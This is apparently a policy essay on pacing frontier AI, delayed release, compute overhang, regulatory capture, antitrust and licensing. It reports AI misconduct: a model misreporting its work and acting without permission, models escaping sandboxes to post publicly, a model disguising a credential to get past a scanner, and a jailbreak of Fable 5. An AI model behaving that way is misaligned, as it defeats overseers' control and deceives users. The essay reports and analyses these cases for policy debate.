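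| What the company does | Size of each step the public sees |
|---|---|
| Releases every model at once | 3 units |
| Holds every model for six months, then releases it | 3 units, six months later |
| Releases only every second model | 6 units |
| Develops at half speed and releases every model at once | 1.5 units |

Skipping models makes the steps between releases larger, but a fixed waiting period does not. Slower development is the best option in the table for giving society time to adapt.

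### Faults found after release and before it

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed their bad ideas, and on 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw the update. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said that the update had done well in its usual tests and that users in a small trial had liked it. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include a specific one for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The company also hadn't fully recognised how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

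That is good evidence for iterative deployment, because OpenAI could hardly have tested for a use it didn't know was common. However, some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway. If OpenAI had listened to them more carefully, it might have caught the fault without involving the public. It could also undo the damage quickly because it had not published the weights.

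OpenAI found faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned launch in October 2026. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission. It sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

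So tests can find serious faults before the public does, even in a model that is otherwise an improvement. Because of the decision, users went without a better model for perhaps a month or two. The case doesn't show that the tests found every fault, since nobody knows what millions of users would have found. It also doesn't show that OpenAI could have written those tests without having seen earlier models in use.

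### Does the public have to do the testing?

A third case suggests that developers can learn about safety from a much smaller group of users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that can work on one problem for a very long time. When staff used it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. Once, it was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but after about an hour it found a weakness in its sandbox and posted them on a public website. Another time, it disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner.

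OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself. Then it replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then gave staff limited access again.

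OpenAI rightly presents this as support for iterative deployment, but no member of the public had used the model. What helped was limited, monitored use that the company could stop, and a rule that delays public release doesn't prevent such use.

Employees are not typical users, of course. Software engineers would probably not have noticed that GPT-4o gave bad advice about marriages. The number of users matters as well. If a fault appears in a fraction *f* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is

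1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| How often the fault appears | 10,000 tests | 1 million conversations in a limited release | 100 million conversations in a general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Once in 1 million | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Once in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

A limited release would almost certainly reveal the most common of these faults and produce about 100 cases of it in total. A general release would reveal it too, but would produce about 10,000 cases if the company did nothing in the meantime. General release is most useful for finding faults that appear once in a million conversations or less. Whether they are worth finding that way depends on how harmful they are. The company can learn from the first few cases of rude language and fix the fault, but the first case of serious help with a biological weapon may lead to catastrophe.

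The table assumes that tests resemble real conversations and that somebody recognises the fault. Both assumptions favour testing too much. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and a user who enjoys flattery won't report it.

Lessons from one setting may also fail to protect a company in another. OpenAI published its account of the new safeguards on 20 July 2026, the same month its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that those agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards.

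### Where OpenAI stands now

OpenAI still says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, but it no longer treats early release as the main way to learn. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, explains how safeguards now guide the speed of development. Beaumont reports that in late September, the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

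OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. The company's autumn policy paper also supports pacing and stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. By November, OpenAI had separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now monitors every internal use in which a model has tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

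Opponents of delay can still quote OpenAI's early 2025 statement that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". They should add that OpenAI also expected that some future models might be too risky for general release. It suggested testing such models in secure settings, giving them only to trusted users, or releasing tools the models invent instead of the models themselves.

### Would a pause end in a jump?

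The second argument is that a slowdown creates overhang, unused potential that builds up and may cause a sudden jump in capability when the slowdown ends. Belrose wrote her essay in September 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest public model and the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause on training anything more powerful. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps, because people would have too little time to notice and correct a fault, and she feared that a pause would cause such a jump.

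The overhang she had in mind was unused computing power. If governments stop companies from training larger models but chips keep improving, companies can train a much larger model the day the pause ends. Delayed release creates a different overhang, unused capability, even when companies are using all their chips. Unused capability consists of things that finished models can already do but that most people don't yet benefit from or prepare for, because the company hasn't released the model or because users haven't discovered its abilities.

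Suppose a government forbids training runs larger than today's largest for *T* years and then lifts the limit all at once. If the computing power available for one run would grow by a factor *g* each year, the first run after the pause can be *g*^*T* times as large as the last one before it. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. That gives a factor of 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty. But companies also spend more each year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year.

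| Length of pause | Increase if only chips improve | Increase if computing power grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.03 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.15 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 16 times |

For comparison, GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3, by Epoch AI's estimates. A two-year pause could therefore end in a large step, though a smaller one than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A six-week postponement like Anthropic's would hardly produce a step.

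Even after the jump, AI would be no more advanced than it would have been without the pause, but people would face two years of progress at once. A jump would happen only if companies kept buying chips that they couldn't use for larger training runs, though they might want them anyway to serve customers. Companies would also have to be able to use the extra computing power immediately, and the government would have to lift the limit suddenly.

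Belrose argues that even ending a pause gradually can't fully solve the problem, because the computing power that companies may legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. That is true only if the rules let companies catch up. If computing power normally doubles twice a year, a one-year pause leaves companies two doublings behind. If the legal limit then rises by three doublings a year, they catch up after two years of unusually fast growth. If it rises by two, growth is never faster than normal and AI stays a year behind. The second schedule avoids the jump, but the government has to keep enforcing it. The stronger part of Belrose's objection is her doubt that real governments would manage a carefully designed phase-out at all.

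She also gives a reason to worry less. She expects slow progress by default because each extra unit of computing power improves a model less than the one before. If she is right, a sixteenfold increase would improve models much less than it sounds.

Research ideas, like chips, can accumulate while training is paused. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's postponed training run hardly delays dangerous capabilities, because research continues in the meantime. A rule that stops only the largest training runs may therefore gain little time and leave a backlog of improvements for the next run. Slowing research as well as training would leave a smaller backlog.

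### Grace's replies

Katja Grace had already considered several of these arguments in December 2022, nine months before Belrose's essay. Grace describes three ways in which speed might bring safety:

- Fast progress now may mean smoother progress, so that no single group shoots ahead and people aren't caught out by systems much more powerful than they expected.
- If people can slow AI down only for a limited time, they may do better to save that time for later, when more advanced models make safety research more useful.
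- If progress draws on a potential that grows at its own rate, such as the money available for chips, then using it up now means slower progress later. Researchers would get more years with models that are advanced enough to learn from but not yet catastrophic.

She finds all three plausible, "but also plausibly wrong", and says she knows of no decisive analysis. Her stronger reply is that extra time is useful for more than laboratory work. A short delay could make a longer one possible, because in a year or two relations between countries may improve, or the public may change its mind quickly, as it did about Covid in February 2020.

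To illustrate her second point, suppose next year's models would make a month of safety research twice as productive as it is now. Waiting until then to slow down is better only if the chance of still being able to do so is above 50 per cent. Someone who expects competition to get fiercer, or AI to start improving itself much faster, should favour slowing down now.

### What happens behind closed doors

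The third argument is about secrecy. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research pointed out that a company may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it, because the model can speed up the company's own research. Outsiders might then not know the model exists. If it were pursuing aims of its own while helping to build its successors, only a few employees would be able to notice. The paper recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, restrict which staff and systems can use a model and for what, and share key information with governments.

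Delaying public release makes this worse if nothing else changes. If a company holds back every model for six months and keeps training, its employees are always at least six months ahead of everyone else. If progress doubles in speed, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, those six months contain as much progress as a year used to.

There is already a gap between internal and public models. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a famous geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and two months later it was still letting only some of its staff use that model. The same model broke out of its sandbox to post a new technique for training small language models faster, as an entry in a public competition. OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other competitors had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it, according to OpenAI.

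However, a company can tell the public about a model's dangers without releasing it. OpenAI said in August that a coming model, Astra, might be capable of critically dangerous hacking. On 1 September it confirmed this in *Path to Astra* and said that the model would need stronger safeguards. Release also reveals less than it seems to, because customers can see a model's answers but not how the company trained it or what it does inside the company's own systems.

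Clem Delangue of Hugging Face makes the related argument that alignment needs researchers outside the large companies. His company hosts open models, so he has an interest in saying so, but there are good reasons to agree. Outsiders can pursue ideas that a company has no commercial reason to fund, and they can check its claims about its own products. Belrose notes that before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on, and she thinks their mostly theoretical work achieved very little.

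But outside researchers don't all need the same kind of access. Someone who studies whether a model lies to its users can do much of that through an ordinary account. Someone who wants to trace a lie to the model's internal workings needs the weights, and open-weight models trail the closed frontier by about four months in general ability. If a fault first appears in the best closed model in January, outside researchers may have to wait until May to study it that way. Companies could close part of the gap by letting outside researchers work with unreleased models, though they may not choose their harshest critics.

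### What would people do with more time?

Amodei accepts much of this reasoning as a description of the past. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that studying them to learn about the risks of powerful AI was like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise.

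Belrose's argument about feedback is therefore much weaker now. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, and she found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned. A slowdown now would leave them with models that mislead users and break out of sandboxes, which are the faults they need to study. She also expected ordinary training to remove hidden bad intentions, because training adjusts everything inside a model in whatever direction improves its score. But GPT-6.1 Astra came out of training more deceptive than its predecessor. Its deception falls far short of secret plotting, but it shows that training doesn't remove dishonesty by itself.

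Extra time lets developers make repairs like those to OpenAI's long-running model, which included new tests, better training and monitors that can stop a model in the middle of a task. It is unclear whether one or two more years of such work would be enough. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that good engineering and moderate caution will also work for much more powerful ones. If Mowshowitz is right, the extra time is still useful but will reduce the risk less than Amodei hopes.

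Amodei's answer to secrecy is the embedded evaluators, who could examine unreleased models and the training process, which customers can't do. They could have seen the long-running model's misbehaviour as it happened. If they are independent enough to report what they find, the secrecy argument is much weaker. They can't replace the public entirely, because a small team can't imitate millions of users. A company may also insist on keeping some findings confidential, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence.

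The arguments in this debate don't all apply to the same policies:

| Argument | Against delaying release while development continues | Against slowing development while release continues |
|---|---|---|
| Use reveals faults | Strong if nobody can use the model, weak if some people can | Weak, because people have longer to study each model |
| Society adapts in steps | Applies if the company skips models | Supports slowing down |
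| Unused computing power | Doesn't apply | Strong against a long pause that ends suddenly, weak against pacing |
| Unused capability | Applies | Supports slowing down, because users can catch up |
| Secrecy | Strong unless outsiders can see internal models | Doesn't apply, or supports slowing down |

Most of the safety arguments against waiting are therefore arguments against developing models quickly in private while showing the public little. A developer trying to learn as much as possible about safety would train more slowly and give outsiders early access to each model, starting with a small group. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected users from its faults, but it also denied access to most of the people who might have learned from those faults.

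## Who gains power when release needs permission?

OpenAI decided on its own to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Under pre-release approval, a public authority would make such decisions, and under restricted access, someone has to choose who gets the model. Many opponents object less to the delay than to the power this gives whoever decides. Some fear that the leading companies will shape the rules to keep competitors out, or will use safety as cover for an agreement not to compete. Others fear that a government will give permits to its friends and refuse them to its critics.

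### How regulation can protect the regulated

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation and get it. A rule can be worth millions to each of a few firms while costing each customer a few dollars, so the firms lobby hard and most customers never hear of it. The firms often want protection from new rivals. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Firms also want the government to hold back substitutes, as butter producers wanted it to do with margarine.

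When firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, economists call it regulatory capture. In AI, it could begin with the fixed cost of safety tests. If the tests cost $25 million, which is Scott Alexander's estimate for a large company, they would take up 0.05 per cent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion and 5 per cent for one that brings in $500 million.

The content of the rules may matter more. Regulators are likely to take their standards from the leading companies, which have the most experience of testing frontier models. A rule might require developers to watch for misuse and cut off users who break the terms. Companies that sell access already do this, but a developer that publishes weights can't, so the rule would remove the cheapest substitute for the closed models, much as the butter producers hoped to do with margarine.

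But capture is usually partial. Sam Peltzman, who had studied the fall in new drugs after 1962, extended Stigler's theory in 1976. He argued that politicians need votes from customers as well as support from industry, so they rarely give an industry everything it wants. Most voters are uneasy about AI, so Congress has reasons to regulate it whatever the companies ask for.

### What critics think Anthropic wants

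David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and in July 2026 of wanting to avoid competition. Chamath Palihapitiya made a version of the same charge when he complained that Amodei's plan would end open-source AI.

In the autumn, several writers also pointed to commercial motives. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay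 Anthropic's share sale. According to Karpf, the company was preparing that sale and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion when Amodei called for a slowdown.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed, and he asked the Senate for regulation in July 2023, when Chinese models were no threat to his sales. So he probably means what he says about the danger. Self-interest may still shape his proposals, because a sincere person can easily come to prefer the safety rule that suits his company.

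Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. The postponed training run is a good recent example, since a company that only wanted to slow its rivals would have no reason to slow itself first. But Anthropic can end its voluntary steps whenever it likes, while the law it wants would bind everybody.

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University and a longstanding critic of the FDA, has remarked that regulatory capture doesn't explain support for a pause. Firms usually capture a regulator to sell more, and a full pause would stop the leading companies from building the products they most want to sell. Many signers of the 2023 letter were academics with no AI company to protect. One exception was Elon Musk, who was then setting up xAI and would have gained time to catch up. Tabarrok's argument is a weaker defense of licensing,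 because licensing lets approved companies keep selling while others wait.

### Who pays to fight regulation?

Companies have also spent heavily to prevent strict rules. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By early 2026 Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

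At that point the two campaigns against strict rules had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic had given to the other side, Public First Action, which also had other donors. If strict rules benefited large AI companies in general, one would expect those companies to fund the campaign for them. Most of the money from large donors went to the campaigns against them, which suggests that many large firms expect to lose from regulation, though Anthropic could still expect to gain at their expense.

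### Judging the rule and not its supporters

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. The Baptists had moral reasons, while the bootleggers wanted a day without legal competition. The effect on drinkers was the same whichever group had persuaded the legislature. Similarly, whether Amodei's motives are selfless or financial, his rules could entrench Anthropic and could also prevent a catastrophe.

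The likely effect on competition depends on the rule.

| Rule | Who probably gains an advantage |
|---|---|
| The same tests for every developer | Large companies, which spread the cost over more revenue |
| Tests only for developers above a certain size | Developers just below the threshold |
| A duty to monitor users and cut them off | Companies that sell access, at the expense of open weights |
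| A wait before a record-breaking model can help build its successor | Followers, who get time to catch up |
| Access for vetted users only | The vetted users, and whoever does the vetting |

The fourth row complicates Sacks's argument. The wording of the waiting-period clause matters more for competition than Amodei's motives. If the wait applies only to a model that beats all existing ones, it handicaps the leader, which critics say is Anthropic. If it applies to any model much better than its developer's last one, followers have to wait too and the leader keeps its place.

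Thresholds like California's address much of the worry about small firms. Amodei's June proposal would test only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). But as chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers each year unless somebody raises it. A threshold also doesn't help a large developer that wants to publish its weights.

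### When does a joint slowdown become a cartel?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can slow down on its own, but rivals that agree to slow down together might break the law even if nobody mentions prices, because customers also benefit when companies compete to make better products.

Antitrust authorities have twice accused carmakers of turning cooperation on pollution into an agreement to do less about it. In 1969 the US Justice Department alleged that the big American manufacturers had used a joint pollution research programme to delay equipment that would have reduced smog. They settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

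Good intentions are not a defence either. An association of American engineers once banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978, holding that an association can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and that only Congress can make that exception.

An example shows why worried companies might want an exemption anyway, and why outsiders distrust them for wanting one. Suppose two companies each take in $15 billion a year and spend $10 billion of it on training to keep up with the other. Slowing down halves a company's spending, but a company that slows down alone loses half its customers to its rival. The table shows the first company's annual profit.

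| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| First company races | $5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| First company slows down | $2.5 billion | $10 billion |

Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so neither slows down alone. If they can bind each other to slow down, both double their profit. But their profit would double even if their models were harmless, and their customers would wait longer for better ones. A company's wish for such an agreement is therefore weak evidence that AI is dangerous. Amodei says one merit of coordinated pacing is that developers would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A law that slowed both companies would raise their profits just as much, but legislators could set the limit in public and stop the companies from also agreeing on prices.

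### The waiver and the lawsuit

Reports differ on how broad an antitrust exemption the AI companies want. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Law360) reports that AI companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July would cover only the sharing of information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes a separate attempt to pass an exemption through the defence bill.

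An antitrust waiver that lets AI companies share threat information is easy to defend. Customers lose almost nothing from the sharing, since they don't benefit when a trick that defeats one company's safeguards also works on another's. A waiver that lets companies agree on how fast to improve their models needs a strong case that the danger is real, because such an agreement takes away part of what customers pay for.

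Sacks rejects both an antitrust waiver and an approval system. "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel," he wrote, as reprinted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He thinks the companies should slow down if they are worried, because they are the ones at the frontier. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes him as saying that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it". But such an agreement could get them sued. His advice therefore works only if each company slows down separately, and the first to do so loses ground to its competitors.

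Five days after Sacks's post, four consumers did sue. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction, and say that the slowdown may harm paid subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs have no leaked emails. They rely on what the executives said in public:

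- Amodei proposed pacing and wrote that some of the talks would need a waiver.
- Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption.
- The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Stan notes that the plaintiffs don't call the safety concerns fake. They have little need to after the engineers' case. Their difficulty is that courts want evidence of an actual agreement, and several companies can praise the same idea without making one. Lehane's remark is their best evidence, but talks about test methods would be far less suspect than talks about release dates.

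Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Earlier, in August, Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He saw more danger of monopoly in chips, power and construction.

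Companies that want both a law and an exemption that lets them coordinate may be sincere, because Congress may take years to pass the law and they may want an agreement in the meantime. But they no longer need an agreement once a law limits everybody's speed, so any exemption should expire when the law takes effect.

AI companies may not need an antitrust waiver for most safety work. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more cooperation than the debate over a waiver suggests. Companies can, for example, describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, or register a joint research venture and face lower damages if they lose in court. These options suit shared tests and research, but they offer much less certain protection for a speed limit, which is the part of Amodei's plan that would slow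 companies down.

### A permit is also a weapon

An official who can refuse a permit can influence how a company behaves without ever refusing one. A company that expects to need approval three times a year has a reason to avoid criticising the people who give it. So does a hospital or a newspaper that needs a place on a list of approved users.

In February 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. A federal judge in California blocked these measures the next month as probable retaliation for the company's public criticism, though an appeals court in Washington let a related designation stand while the case continued. The government took these measures using its powers as a customer, but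 if releasing a model had required a license, it could have kept new Claude models from every customer in the country.

Supporters of approval know about this danger. The Context reports that Amodei wants to limit the power to block models to four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. An independent agency might help too, but American agencies are becoming less independent. Presidents have traditionally had little influence over the FTC, but the antitrust lawyer Nadine Jones told News From The States that Trump's recent moves suggest he wants a much more hands-on approach. All three main proposals in Congress would put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose leaders the president can dismiss.

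The danger exists even without a licensing law. In June, the government used existing export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A licensing law could leave officials with less discretion than they have today if it named the permitted reasons for restricting a model and let companies appeal quickly, but a vague law would give them more.

### Is publishing a model free speech?

Opponents also have a First Amendment argument, which grew out of a dispute over encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon, so Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program online. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, holding that source code can be speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It also held that the licensing system was unlawful because officials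 had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and too little supervision by the courts. The court later withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

Later cases were less favourable to publishers. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that the government may have a legitimate interest in what the code does when it runs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court also regarded code as speech but let the government restrict its function, and upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs.

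A model's weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads Bernstein's code. People want them mainly for what they do. But researchers do study weights and publish them as part of their findings, so the argument still has some force for weights. It is stronger for a scientific paper or a training program, and weaker for a company that sells access to a model on its own computers. It hardly applies to pacing, which restricts what a company does in its laboratory.

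Even where the argument succeeds, it may do more to change a licensing law than to prevent one, because the judges in Bernstein's case objected largely to missing safeguards, which Congress could add.

### Howard's age of dislightenment

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, made the broadest case about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was answering a proposal by AI researchers and policy specialists for standards, registration and possibly licensing of frontier models. His argument runs as follows:

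1. A general-purpose model, like a pen or a computer, can serve almost any purpose, so its developer can't guarantee that nobody will do harm with it.
2. A regulator that insists on such a guarantee therefore has to control who gets the full model.
3. Large companies and governments will keep full access, and everybody else will get a limited version through an interface.
4. If AI becomes as powerful as the supporters of licensing expect, the people with full access will be able to dominate everyone else.
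5. That much power attracts people who want to abuse it, so the rules could bring about the disaster they were supposed to prevent.

Howard uses "dislightenment" to mean a reversal of the Enlightenment, when societies learned to trust ordinary people with printing, education and the vote. He would regulate harmful uses and keep development open.

The argument is unusual among objections to regulation because it gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful and doesn't depend on the danger being small. But the third step is less inevitable than he suggests. Many rules would let companies publish all but a few models, and regulators can require a developer to reduce particular risks without demanding a guarantee against all misuse.

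Whether wide access makes people safer also depends on the threat. If one group tries to dominate the rest, equally good models would help the rest resist. If one person in a million would use a model to start a pandemic, giving it to more people makes an attack more likely, and the other 999,999 may not be able to develop a defence in time. Howard's case for wide access is therefore stronger when the threat is political domination than when it is biological weapons.

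Open weights also spread power less evenly than the printing press did, because few individuals have the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3. Publishing such a model gives companies, universities and foreign governments independence, but individuals gain it only if someone rents them the computing power.

People who use the best models inside the companies that built them stand to gain the most from Howard's third step. Delaying only public release increases their advantage, while limiting internal use reduces it. Someone who shares Howard's fear therefore has a good reason to support the limits on internal use in Amodei's plan.

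### Power without permits

The leading companies became powerful before anyone needed a permit. Training a frontier model costs so much that only a handful of companies do it, and recursive self-improvement could favour whichever already has the best model. Deregulation won't by itself put ordinary people or small firms in charge. Chinese developers have done more than any American rule to keep the market open, by giving away models that are a few months behind the frontier.

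A developer can also restrict access without a law requiring it. Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview. It may have chosen well, but no legislature set the criteria, and an organisation it turned down had no regulator to appeal to.

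## Could an approval system work, and would liability do better?

Someone who believes that some models are too dangerous to release may still oppose an approval system because officials might run it badly. They would have to define which models need approval, choose tests, set a passing standard, decide in time and hear appeals. In the summer of 2026, the US government controlled releases by two companies without publicly explaining how it would do any of these things.

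### Eighteen days in June

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, told security agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

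A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few of its security partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop serving either model to foreign nationals anywhere, including those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

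Martijn Rasser, who writes on technology and national security, reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that Amazon researchers had apparently found a way round Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the Treasury Secretary. The Commerce Department's letter didn't explain its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

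The technique got Fable to point out some software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government never published its evidence.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Public access to Fable returned on 1 July.

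On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers at the government's request, after sending officials the customers' names for feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The model had not crossed OpenAI's threshold for critical hacking ability. OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step and wrote that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

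The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but only participating companies know the details, according to the AI Now Institute. In *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether companies can still share models with foreign governments.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single one did, because after 12 June every company knew what might happen if it refused a request. A president could secretly name one party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other's. Conner accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary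 power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

The episode is strong evidence against leaving control to officials' discretion but much weaker evidence against a statutory system, because a statute can fix most of what went wrong. Officials had published no criteria, did not have to explain their decisions, and had no convenient power between doing nothing and imposing an export ban. The ban's legal basis was also doubtful. A customer of Anthropic sued on 23 June, and according to a Harvard Law Review analysis that Rasser cites, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server.

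However, a new law would not bring in new people. The main bills in Congress would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also issued the June order.

Rasser wants a statutory agency to review the security of AI models, with its own emergency powers, enough money, and protection against capture. He thinks the events of June support creating such an agency, rather than the usual objection that companies would capture it, because one company's unchecked claim had just shut down another's product. The agency would have proportionate remedies. In June, for example, it might have given Anthropic a week to block the technique while Fable stayed online. If that failed, it could have restricted requests related to hacking, and withdrawn the model only as a last resort.

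### Which models need approval?

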